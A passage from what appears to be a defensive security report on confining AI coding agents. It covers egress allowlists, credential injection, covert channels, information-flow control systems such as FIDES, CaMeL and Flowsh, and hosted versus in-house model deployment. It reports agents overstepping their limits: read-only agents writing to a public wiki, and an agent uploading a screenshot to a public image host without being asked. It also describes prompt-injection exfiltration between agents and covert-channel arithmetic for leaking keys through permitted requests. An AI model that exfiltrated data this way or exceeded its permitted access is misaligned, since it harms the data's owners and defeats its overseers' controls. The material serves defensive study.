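A checkpoint's policy may be to let everything through. Vercel's sandboxes, for example, have unrestricted internet access until the customer sets a rule. A default-deny policy instead lets nothing out unless it matches an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions. The list can change during a job. In Vercel's example, the network is open while trusted commands install libraries, closes to everything but the model's API while the agent's code runs, opens to a single storage location to deliver the results, and then closes completely.

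Allowlists usually name whole hosts. GitHub keeps the bank's private repository and millions of public ones under the same hostname, so code that is allowed to reach the private repository can reach the public ones too. After data left Claude Cowork through an approved domain, Anthropic stopped thinking of its allowlist as a filter on destinations and began to call it a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the code access to everything the domain offers. Its proxy now passes requests to Anthropic's own API only if they carry the token issued to the virtual machine they come from, so it checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going.

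Rules about paths and methods are narrower, but a rule that permits all GET requests can still let data out. A GET request is meant only to fetch a page, but the page's address can contain data, and the server that receives the request can keep it. Kim and colleagues therefore count every request as a possible leak, and mention OpenAI agents that could only read the web yet managed to write to a public wiki. They also point out that fetching a page is usually harmless, but not if its address contains something confidential. Any fixed list must therefore either permit the site and risk a leak or block it and prevent legitimate work.

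Credentials need separate treatment because a stolen one remains useful after the sandbox is gone. With credential injection, the code sends its request without a credential, and the checkpoint adds one after the request leaves the sandbox. Generated code can then use the bank's repository but has no credential to copy. The checkpoint attaches the credential only to requests for its intended destination, and the bank can further limit what the credential allows, say to submitting a proposed change. Claude Cowork's virtual machine gets only a limited, single-session token that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

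If the phished employee had worked this way, Claude would have had no credentials file to read, but it could still have used the credentials. Code that can submit a change to the repository can submit a bad one, and credential injection only limits which requests carry the token.

### The confinement problem

Even a perfect allowlist doesn't fully solve what *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) calls the confinement problem. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and must keep the program from passing that data to anyone else. In our example, the customer is the bank, and the program is any code the agent writes or downloads. Lampson thought leaks were harder to notice than bad work, because they usually leave no evidence such as wrong answers.

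He listed ways the program could leak data, from the obvious to the obscure. It could save the data in a file that the program's owner reads later, or send the owner a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open them. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that a second program on the same machine could read the message from the changes in speed.

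Lampson called the last of these a covert channel, meaning a route that nobody intended for passing information. The bill differs because it is meant to inform the program's owner, and the program hides something extra in it. Later writers have often defined the term differently, but the distinction matters little for an egress filter, because in both cases the rules allow each visible action.

Such a channel can carry up to log₂ *N* bits per request, where *N* is the number of permitted requests that code in the sandbox can choose from freely. This assumes that someone outside can see which request the code chose, perhaps from the server's logs. A sequence of *k* requests can take *N*^*k* forms, and a secret of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible values. The code can therefore send the secret if *N*^*k* is at least 2^*b*, which means that *k* must be at least *b* / log₂ *N*.

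If the bank permits downloads of 1,024 libraries and nothing else, the choice of library in each download carries 10 bits, so 26 downloads are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Each is a valid GET request for a real library from an approved host. Forbidding repeats hardly helps, because 26 different libraries in a chosen order still carry more than 259 bits. If an observer can distinguish four possible delays before each request, timing adds another 2 bits per request.

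By the same arithmetic, leaking a one-gigabyte customer database through this channel would take about 800 million downloads, which somebody would notice. An egress filter can therefore make bulk theft impractical, even if it can't stop every attempt to leak a key. Passwords and keys are short enough to leak this way, which is another reason to use credential injection.

The surest remedy in Lampson's paper is to prevent the program from contacting anything, which he considered impractical. His second is masking: the customer determines everything that goes into the channel, so the program can't encode a message in its choices. The bank could come close by copying all 1,024 libraries to its own server in advance. Outsiders would then see the same downloads whichever libraries the code later used. Where masking is too burdensome, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.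 A cap of five outside requests per task would limit the library channel to 50 bits, plus whatever the timing reveals.

### Labels that follow the data

An allowlist permits the same requests whether or not the program has just read a secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper, compares this kind of access control to a gate and recommends adding information-flow control, which tracks where information goes after access is granted. Information-flow control labels data, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and blocks labelled data from reaching unsuitable destinations.

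*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on this principle at Microsoft. Each piece of data has a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if the bank's payments team and auditors may read one document, and the payments team and customer support may read another, only the payments team may read a summary of the two.

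The system checks labels before each tool call. An integrity rule permits an action with real consequences only if everything that influenced the decision came from trusted sources. A confidentiality rule permits a message only if all its recipients may read what it contains. The model doesn't decide the result of either check, so a prompt injection can't bypass them by manipulating the model.

Language models make the labels hard to apply, because a model reads its whole context at once and nobody can say for certain which parts influenced its answer. If we cautiously assume that all of them did, one email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can do little afterwards.

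FIDES and another design, CaMeL, avoid this by using two models, as Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model sees only trusted text and decides what to do, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a request to send Julie a summary of a company's job applicants. The planning model writes a short program that fetches the records, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to Julie. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in the applicants' records might spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the program was written before the records were read.

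FIDES plans as it goes. When a tool returns data whose label would restrict the conversation, the system stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, which applies the tighter label to the conversation, or have the quarantined model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of untrusted information, so a policy may let it influence an action even if it would forbid a whole paragraph from doing so.

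FIDES leaves covert channels open. Its formal guarantee covers the data the agent puts into its tool calls, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls, in what order and when. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but rejected it because it would essentially ban every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

### What the guarantees cost in completed tasks

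Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Against an ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did when the label rules were enforced. Without attacks, however, the agent's average task completion rate fell from about 84% to 50%. An ordinary agent under the same rules completed 42% of tasks, so the hidden variables recovered only part of the loss. Some tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. For example, one banking task told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. GPT-4o also confused variable names, which OpenAI's o1 reasoning model handled better.

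CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published tests of CaMeL on teams of agents using five models. On 112 professional tasks, it reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from older models. Without any protection, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model.

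Every attack that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In the job-applicant example, a coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to a second agent that sends messages. The second agent's planner treated the whole text as a request from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for data, which the receiving planner can't read. No attack then succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models.

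In these tests, CaMeL had no policy on where data may go. The results show that an attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but they don't measure how well CaMeL keeps private data out of steps already in the plan. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, also helped test it here.

Neither system, as first built, could handle a shell, where one command may start dozens of programs with unpredictable effects. Flowsh, which several of the FIDES researchers helped write, instead monitors what each command does. The kernel reports each file the command opens, and the proxy reports each server it contacts. Flowsh adds their labels to that of the agent's context. It checks every network request before sending it, because nobody can recall data that a server has received. It holds file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the rules allow it and otherwise asks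 the user.

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues reported tests of defences with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, each run three times. They assumed that once an attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. They tested each defence both without approvals and with an ideal approver, who judged without error every action that the defence couldn't guarantee was safe.

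| Defence | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals | Tasks completed with an ideal approver | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 94.1% | 100% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Fixed allowlists, based on Claude Code's | 76.5% | 7.7% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Read-only files, package servers only | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Labels on the agent but not inside the shell | 35.3% | 0% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
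| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

Flowsh did best among the defences that stopped every attack. The fixed allowlists did better than their place in the table suggests, though. Agents completed more tasks with them than with Flowsh when nobody was available to approve anything, and the allowlists blocked every attempt to steal data. The only attack that got past them overwrote a settings file. But every attempted theft sent data to the attacker's own server, which no sensible allowlist would include, so the test didn't cover theft through an approved site.

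Assuming an ideal approver also makes Flowsh's results look better, whereas Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through even at the start of a session. Flowsh does make the approver's job easier, since in 39 of 45 attacks the first request concerned the attack itself, and its requests state which files or destinations are at stake. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this leads people to better decisions.

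Flowsh has smaller drawbacks too. A shell command took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in an unrestricted sandbox, and whole tasks took 17–34% longer. Flowsh also stops all of a command's programs when the command ends, so the bank's agent couldn't start a test database with one command and query it with the next.

### When labels spread until little is allowed

Critics of information-flow control object that labels only get stricter, a problem researchers call label creep. *APPA*, published in July 2026, proves that in a system like those above, an action can remove permitted readers or lower the level of trust, but no action can restore either. If the context starts with readers *R*₀ and the agent then reads data with reader lists *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, the remaining readers are *R*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ, the people on every list. After a day's work across several departments,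 that may include nobody beyond the people working with the agent.

In the Flowsh results, the agent completed all 24 runs of tasks that involved only trusted data or only public data without needing approvals. Without approvals, it completed 6 of 27 runs of tasks that mixed untrusted and confidential data. That mixture is common at a bank, where an agent might read documentation for a public software library while it edits private code.

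One reply is to arrange the work so that labels have less chance to spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents that pass data to each other, and counted the share of tool calls that ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread least when agents could contact each other directly, since every intermediary that relays sensitive data picks up its label. Using more agents also helped, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But direct links multiply quickly as a team grows, and someone has to monitor each one. Labels still spread under even the best arrangement. The simulation used no actual models, and a sensitive label doesn't always block a call, so the results show how often calls could be blocked more than how much work would be lost.

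Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline*, a November 2026 paper, reports a method that removed half of the unnecessary labels on an agent using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but missed a real flow of data in 3.9% of runs. This may be a worthwhile trade-off for a bank, but it gives up the main attraction of information-flow control, which was that it relied on firm rules rather than estimates.

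That leaves declassification, a deliberate decision to relax a label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no arrangement of agents can avoid it. A person can decide case by case. In the Flowsh tests, an ideal approver raised completion of the mixed tasks from 6 to 21 of 27 runs. A system can also apply a standing rule. Flowsh's rule lets confidential data go anywhere if everything that influenced the request is trusted, on the assumption that the user must have intended it.

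That assumption is risky in the case of the phished employee, because a prompt that the user pastes counts as trusted. If the credentials file also carried a trusted label, Flowsh's standing rule would let the request through, and only a separate limit on files or destinations would stop it. Kim and colleagues note that an organisation can remove the rule, but more actions would then need approval and the agent would complete fewer tasks unattended. Labels can therefore refine the basic controls on files and egress, but a bank that adopted labels would still need those controls.

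Labels, as researchers have tested them, also don't limit the data that goes to the model itself. FIDES and Flowsh both assume that no adversary can see the agent's exchanges with its model, so they check only what the agent sends elsewhere. The bank's fee module could carry a label that forbids sending it to any outsider and still go to a hosted model with every request. Costa and colleagues also allow for checking what goes to the model, which would treat the model's operator as another recipient. But if the bank reserved its source code for its own staff and applied this check strictly, an agent with a hosted model could not read the code it was supposed to repair.

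## The case for running the model in-house

A bank that lets only its own staff see its source code can still use an agent to repair that code if the bank runs the model itself. People who favour this arrangement argue that an organisation should never send a provider data that the provider must not have. Contracts and retention settings only govern what a provider does with data after receiving it. An organisation that sends no data doesn't have to trust the provider's staff, its security, or the government of the country where it is based.

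In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Dave Driggers, who runs the hosting company Cirrascale, recalls that his customers first worried about handing over their stored data, and only later realised that their employees' prompts and the model's answers were private too. Driggers sells private deployments, so he benefits from this concern. But coding agents make the concern stronger, because they send a provider far more than an employee would type.

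### How far the model can move

Vendors use words such as "private" and "sovereign" for arrangements that still send every prompt to somebody else. The arrangement that changes the least is a private network connection to a hosted model, which hides the traffic's timing and volume from outsiders but still gives the provider every prompt. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, for example, says that Google may log prompts to its hosted service to detect abuse, and that customers who want nothing retained have to take specific steps.

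A sovereign cloud is one that a chosen country's law and operators control. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes Google's plan to offer Gemini in such a cloud, called Google Cloud Dedicated. Local partners run it and can keep it going for up to 12 months without a connection to Google. In extreme cases, they can also block Google's updates. The customer or the partner can keep the root encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. As of November 2026, Google had not given a launch date. The bank's prompts would still leave the bank, but would go to a local operator. External keys would help most with stored data, because a model can only work on decrypted text.

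Some developers let customers run a proprietary model on their own hardware while keeping its parameters secret. The parameters are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a usable copy could run the model without paying for it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so a customer such as a bank can download them once and run the model on its own servers without the developer learning what it is used for. An air-gapped system, which has no outside network connection, can hold either kind of model.

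| Form | Hardware | Keys | Logs | Updates | What still leaves the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private connection to a hosted model | Provider | Provider, though some customers hold keys for stored data | Provider, under its retention terms | Provider | Every prompt |
| Sovereign cloud, as planned for Gemini | Local partner runs it | Customer or partner can hold the root keys | Local partner runs the systems that produce them | From Google, but the partner can block them | Every prompt, to the local partner |
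| Proprietary model on customer hardware, such as connected Gemini | Customer | Google controls access to the model | Customer, with some of Google's logging services switched on | Google | Management and checking traffic |
| Open-weight model on own servers | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer decides | Nothing that the model needs |
| Air-gapped Gemini | On the customer's premises, supplied through Google | Customer | Customer | Somebody carries them in | Nothing over a network |

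### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud software that runs in other organisations' data centres. In April 2025, Google announced that it would offer Gemini there. Until then, according to Shirodkar (2025) in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, organisations that had to keep data on their premises could use only open-source models and usually had to assemble the system themselves. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes a connected version, which runs on the customer's hardware while Google manages the software, and an air-gapped version, which runs on hardware that Google supplies and needs no connection to Google.

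To get the connected version, the bank would first buy a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, in an exact configuration Google has certified. It would then send Google the machine's identification numbers, and a Google technician would visit to install the software. The bank's agents would then send their requests to an address on the bank's own network. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* promises that customers can "retain all of your data on your premises".

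The firewall rules in Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* complicate that promise. The machine must be able to reach Google for management, model downloads, address lookups, the correct time and a "recitation check service". In Google's APIs, recitation means an answer that reproduces existing material, such as copyrighted text. The installation page does not explain whether the machine sends Google the answer, a fingerprint of it, or something else. The customer must also enable Google's cloud logging, monitoring and metering services. None of this proves that prompts leave the building, but a bank that chose this product to keep its source code inside should get a written answer about what the recitation check sends before using it.

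Google protects the model by running it in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. Here the operator is the bank, so the area is meant to stop the bank from reading Google's parameters, whereas customers of a hosted service might want one to stop the provider from reading their data. Dell says both the model and the customer's data are encrypted all the way from the system's memory to the graphics processors' memory. The bank can measure how much traffic the machine sends, but it has to trust Google about what the protected software does with the bank's prompts.

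Driggers says that in the version Cirrascale resells, the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protection, he says, the machine shuts down, records the violation, and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again. These are a reseller's claims, and he doesn't explain how a disconnected machine would reload the model after an ordinary power cut, which a bank that depended on the model would need to know.

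Whether Google can switch the model off remotely depends on the version. The connected version uses remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the software it is running so that a remote party can check it. According to Google Cloud's documentation, this check maintains a regular signal, or heartbeat, between the machine and Google. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until it returns. The documentation describes this as a security measure and mentions no off switch, but Google runs the other end of the exchange, so it could presumably stop the model by ending its side of the exchange. A broken internet connection has the same effect, so a server that a bank owns would stop answering half an hour after its connection failed.

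The air-gapped version has no such signal. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Customers can manage their own encryption keys in dedicated hardware modules and decide how long to keep logs. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, the system computes the bill on site, so the customer's usage doesn't appear in Google's online console. Google can't send a shutdown order to a machine that has no connection, but it could still stop supplying updates. Software can also, in principle, carry an expiry date, so a buyer should have the contract rule that out.

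Someone has to carry updates in by hand. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes downloading the initial software on a machine with internet access, copying it to a portable drive, carrying the drive into the isolated site, and comparing a checksum (a short code computed from the files) to make sure nothing has changed. For a smaller, portable version of the product, Google Cloud supplies a digital signature with each update package so the customer can also check who made it.

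This procedure slows repairs at an isolated site. On 26 January 2026, Google Cloud (2026) released an air-gapped update that fixed many vulnerabilities, some with catalogue numbers from 2019 and 2020. Its operating system image was dated 10 December 2025, so even a customer who installed the update on the day of release would have got fixes that were nearly seven weeks old. Outside attackers can't easily reach such a site, but an agent inside it that reads a malicious document could run code that exploits the same unpatched flaws.

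It is harder to tell which Gemini models a customer can get than the marketing suggests. As of June 2026, Google's documentation for the connected version listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025. Sambi announced in April 2026 that connected customers could try the latest Flash models in preview on newer Nvidia hardware. For the platform as a whole, SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger 2.5 Pro, along with Google's open Gemma models and any others the customer wants to install. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* that Google added broader model support to the air-gapped version in October 2026, along with a search tool that lets defence and intelligence staff ask questions about local text, audio and video. Driggers calls Cirrascale's product "full blown Gemini" but doesn't name a version.

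Cirrascale's offer also makes the distinction between Google's two products less clear. It is a single eight-processor server, housed in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's, and advertised in both connected and fully air-gapped forms. Loading a new version of Gemini requires a brief private connection to Google. For customers who can never allow that connection, Cirrascale would wipe the server, take it away and deliver another with the new model.

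### What other developers offer

When Google announced its plan in 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service had no on-premises version, according to TechTarget. That August, OpenAI gave customers a partial alternative by releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It sells its stronger models as hosted services through a growing number of hosts. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were in private preview on Google Cloud by late October 2026.

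Anthropic sells Claude as a hosted model, directly and through the large cloud companies. Digital Matters describes a now generally available version of Claude that Anthropic runs and customers pay for through their Google Cloud bill. A bank that used it couldn't tell from the invoice alone which company received its prompts. Hosting a Claude agent's tools, as described earlier, doesn't change where the model runs.

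Amazon and Microsoft have mostly moved their cloud platforms closer to the customer. In December 2025, Amazon announced AI Factories, which put Amazon-managed servers and AI services in a customer's data centre. Its European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany the following month. Microsoft announced in February 2026 that customers could use its Foundry Local software to run large models on their own hardware without any connection to its cloud. These products give customers a place to run models, but developers can still decline to license their best models for such use. In April 2026, Driggers predicted that other leading developers would soon follow Google.

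The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere have made private deployment a central part of their business. Both publish the parameters of some models and license others to run on customers' own servers. A bank has to read the licences, because Cohere has released several of its models for non-commercial use only. Using Mistral would also mean that a European bank didn't depend on an American developer, though it would probably still depend on American chips.

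### Foreign legal reach

The strongest legal argument for running a model in-house comes from the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are stored. Microsoft had argued that a 2013 US warrant did not cover emails it stored in Ireland, and Congress settled the question by passing the act in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. A promise to keep the bank's prompts in Frankfurt therefore doesn't protect them from a US order if an American company controls them.

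Critics sometimes overstate the powers the Act gives investigators. They still need a valid legal order, normally a warrant if they want the content of messages, and the Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data for which it has no key. This is why sovereign products emphasize keys that the provider doesn't hold. The Act also applies to some European companies, because doing business in the United States can bring a foreign provider under US jurisdiction.

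European law partly conflicts with this. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not recognise a foreign order to transfer personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, although other legal grounds for the transfer may exist. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data, such as source code, that would break European law. A provider may therefore face an American order that it can't obey without breaking European rules. The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific right to challenge an order because of such a conflict only if the other country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. For other countries, providers have to rely on a court's general willingness to weigh foreign law.

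In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French consent. Carniaux said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. Both points matter to the bank, because the US government has the legal power to obtain such data without French consent but isn't known to have done so.

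Lawyers disagree most about sovereign clouds. They dispute whether the American company that wrote the software still has "control" of the data if a European company owns and runs the servers, holds the keys and can refuse updates. The local operator has a good argument that it doesn't, but the answer could depend on details such as who can get in to repair a fault, and no general rule settles them in advance. France's SecNumCloud certification addresses the problem by capping any single non-European shareholder's stake at 24% and their combined stake at 39%. Governments failed to agree on comparable rules for an EU-wide certificate, and a 2024 draft dropped them. According to 葉, Google has warned its partners that Gemini will need project approval in places with strict rules, such as France, and that they can't promise customers that existing certifications will cover it.

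None of these laws generally requires a European bank to run its own model. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to have contracts that state where a supplier processes data, and a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. A bank can meet both requirements with a hosted model. It can also send personal data to American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Courts struck down two earlier arrangements, so a bank that relies on this one runs some risk of having to change its system later.

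A bank that runs the model in-house can still be subject to American law. If it has a branch in New York, a US court may order it to produce data that it controls. But the bank then receives the order itself and can contest it, whereas a provider that receives an order for the bank's data may be forbidden by a court to tell the bank.

### When a provider withdraws access

A provider, or its government, can also cut off the service. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. It is unclear from these statements who disconnected the account, but European officials took the case as a warning that sanctions could interrupt ordinary office software.

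AI developers have cut off customers for their own reasons. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic sharply reduced the Claude access it sold to Windsurf, a coding-tool company that OpenAI was reportedly going to buy. That September, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by entities in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. Neither decision is likely to apply to a bank, but a bank could not have prevented either one.

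The forms of deployment differ greatly in how long they would keep working if the provider cut off access. Connected Gemini would last half an hour without Google's heartbeat signal, which is barely better than a hosted model, even though the server is in the bank's own building. Google Cloud Dedicated would give the bank up to a year to find a replacement. An open-weight model would run for as long as the hardware did, although it would gradually fall behind newer models. If the bank worries only about losing access, a contract with a second hosted provider is a simpler precaution, but it doesn't help if both providers answer to the same government.

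### The bank's agent with its own model

Suppose the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers and connects the coding agent to it. The project instructions, the fee module, the failing test and the error message containing the account number now travel only across the bank's network, however often the loop resends them. When the history grows too long, the bank's own software condenses it. The bank can also read and record the model's hidden reasoning, which a hosted provider would have returned as an encrypted block. This may help the bank find out why the agent did something strange.

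Running the model in-house doesn't change the traffic from the agent's tools. The agent still downloads the date library from a public server and looks up documentation on the web, and its search terms may describe the bug. The ticketing system still receives whatever the agent writes in a ticket, and the agent's software may still send usage reports to its maker. The test run still has access to passwords, and a malicious instruction in the library's documentation can mislead a local model just as it can a hosted one.

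The bank also has a new store of sensitive data to protect. Prompts from every team now pass through one set of servers, and the administrators of those servers could read source code, customer records and reasoning that used to sit in separate systems. If the bank uses the information-flow labels described above, it should treat the model's server as a recipient with its own readers. If the bank ran connected Gemini instead of an open-weight model, Google's management and checking traffic would add to the tool traffic.

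### A small local system

Perot and Chen, whose demonstration of gVisor appeared earlier, built a working example of such a system. Their three agents used the open-weight models GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4. A program called Ollama ran all three models inside one gVisor sandbox, and the agents exchanged messages with each other and their users through a chat server in another. The models took up 173 gigabytes of memory on eight Nvidia L4 graphics processors. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, and its requests to Ollama and the replies stayed on the machine, so no model provider received them.

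One agent, Hermes, ran its generated code in a separate sandbox with its own copy of Docker. Its web browser and each part of its search tool also had their own sandboxes, so malicious code in a web page would have had to escape the browser's sandbox before it could attack the agent's loop.

Perot and Chen call the result "fully self-sovereign", but they ran it on a virtual machine rented from Google Cloud, so Google owned the hardware under all these sandboxes. They write that any Linux computer with similar graphics processors would work, so a bank could repeat the design in its own data centre. The bank would have to change the settings, because Perot and Chen switched off some login checks to keep the instructions short. They also concede that sandboxing every component from every other makes little practical sense.

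For real use, they recommend running the agent's main program in a sandbox that contains neither the credentials nor the software that decides what the agent may do. An agent that can rewrite its own configuration can repair itself, but it shouldn't be able to rewrite its own permissions. Some agents already work this way, such as IronClaw, which uses the credential injection described earlier.

During the demonstration, Perot and Chen asked the OpenClaw agent for a screenshot of gVisor's website. The agent took the screenshot, but its chat window couldn't display it. Without being told to, the agent uploaded the file to a public image-hosting service and replied with a link. The screenshot showed a public web page, so the upload did no harm. If it had shown the bank's payments console, a customer's details would have been on a third party's server, even though the model, the agent and the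 browser all ran locally. An egress rule that blocked unknown sites would have stopped the upload.

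## The case for staying with a hosted model

The agent that uploaded its screenshot would have done the same with a hosted model, and people who prefer hosted models think this case is typical. In their view, a bank that moves the model in-house gets a weaker model and more servers to defend, while its agents' tools stay as risky as before. They argue that most organisations should leave the model with a specialist provider and get strong guarantees about their data.

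Quality is the most obvious reason. *PlanTwin* (2026) acknowledges that local systems such as Ollama keep prompts out of the cloud, but says they give up the strongest hosted models' ability to plan long tasks. A better model can also be safer. In the CaMeL tests described earlier, prompt injections almost never succeeded against the two strongest models, both hosted, even without protection.

Providers also employ full-time security staff. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company's security team has someone on call at every hour of the year. A large bank has such a team too, but a smaller firm may not. A provider can also install a fix on its own servers as soon as it's ready, whereas fixes can reach an air-gapped site weeks late. This advantage depends on the provider patching promptly, which its customers can't easily check.

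Finally, a provider can watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers, and says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. If a thief used the bank's account, the provider might notice the change in behaviour, while a bank running its own model would have to notice it on its own. But to watch for misuse, the provider has to examine the bank's traffic and sometimes keep it, which was the bank's original worry.

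### What the contracts promise

The weakest guarantee is a written promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission. OpenAI dates its policy to March 2023.

A hosted provider can store data in one region and process it in another. OpenAI offers to store customers' content in ten regions, but it runs models within the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. It could store a London bank's prompts in Britain but process them elsewhere. Account details and usage statistics may also leave the region. OpenAI charges 10% extra for the service on eligible models released since March 2026.

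Zero data retention means that the provider doesn't store prompts and answers once it has replied. It still receives and reads them. OpenAI otherwise keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and customers need its approval to opt out. The promise also covers less of an agent's work than of an ordinary chat:

| What the agent uses | OpenAI, under zero data retention | Anthropic, under its older zero-retention terms |
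|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls to the model | No stored content, except encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours | No stored content, but the strongest models are normally excluded |
| Agent service run by the provider | Stored until the customer deletes it | Transcripts stored until the customer deletes them |
| Uploaded files | Stored until deleted or expired | Stored until deleted or expired |
| Batches of requests | Stored until deleted | Stored for 29 days |
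| Code run in the provider's containers | Stored until the container expires or the customer deletes it | Stored for up to 30 days |
| Content flagged as misuse | OpenAI may keep and review it, for customers it has notified | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years |

A developer can accidentally use features that zero retention doesn't cover, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block them. For example, recent versions of its tool for fetching web pages run code by default, so zero retention doesn't cover them until the developer changes a setting. Under Anthropic's separate, stricter arrangement for American health data, the API rejects most requests that use an uncovered feature. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse, whatever the customer has agreed, because US law requires it to report them.

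Zero retention also conflicts with monitoring. Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so a provider that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 for this reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the same problem with requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyber attack.

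Both companies have since designed schemes that keep the data but stop their own staff from reading it. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a bank can store the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan recent traffic and send any warnings to the bank, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI learns the category and severity of each warning but not the content that triggered it.

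Anthropic says it consulted every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the consultation covered large buyers who chose to take part and was not a survey of the market. An organisation that uses the scheme can't run sessions on Anthropic's Managed Agents service or submit batches, and it pays its cloud company for the storage.

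The scanning software has to read the text unencrypted at some point, no matter who holds the keys. Holding the keys lets the bank control who can open the stored logs later, but it still has to rely on the provider's word about what the scanner does. Hardware could provide better evidence. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes using hardware for safety checks but calls this "an open area of exploration".

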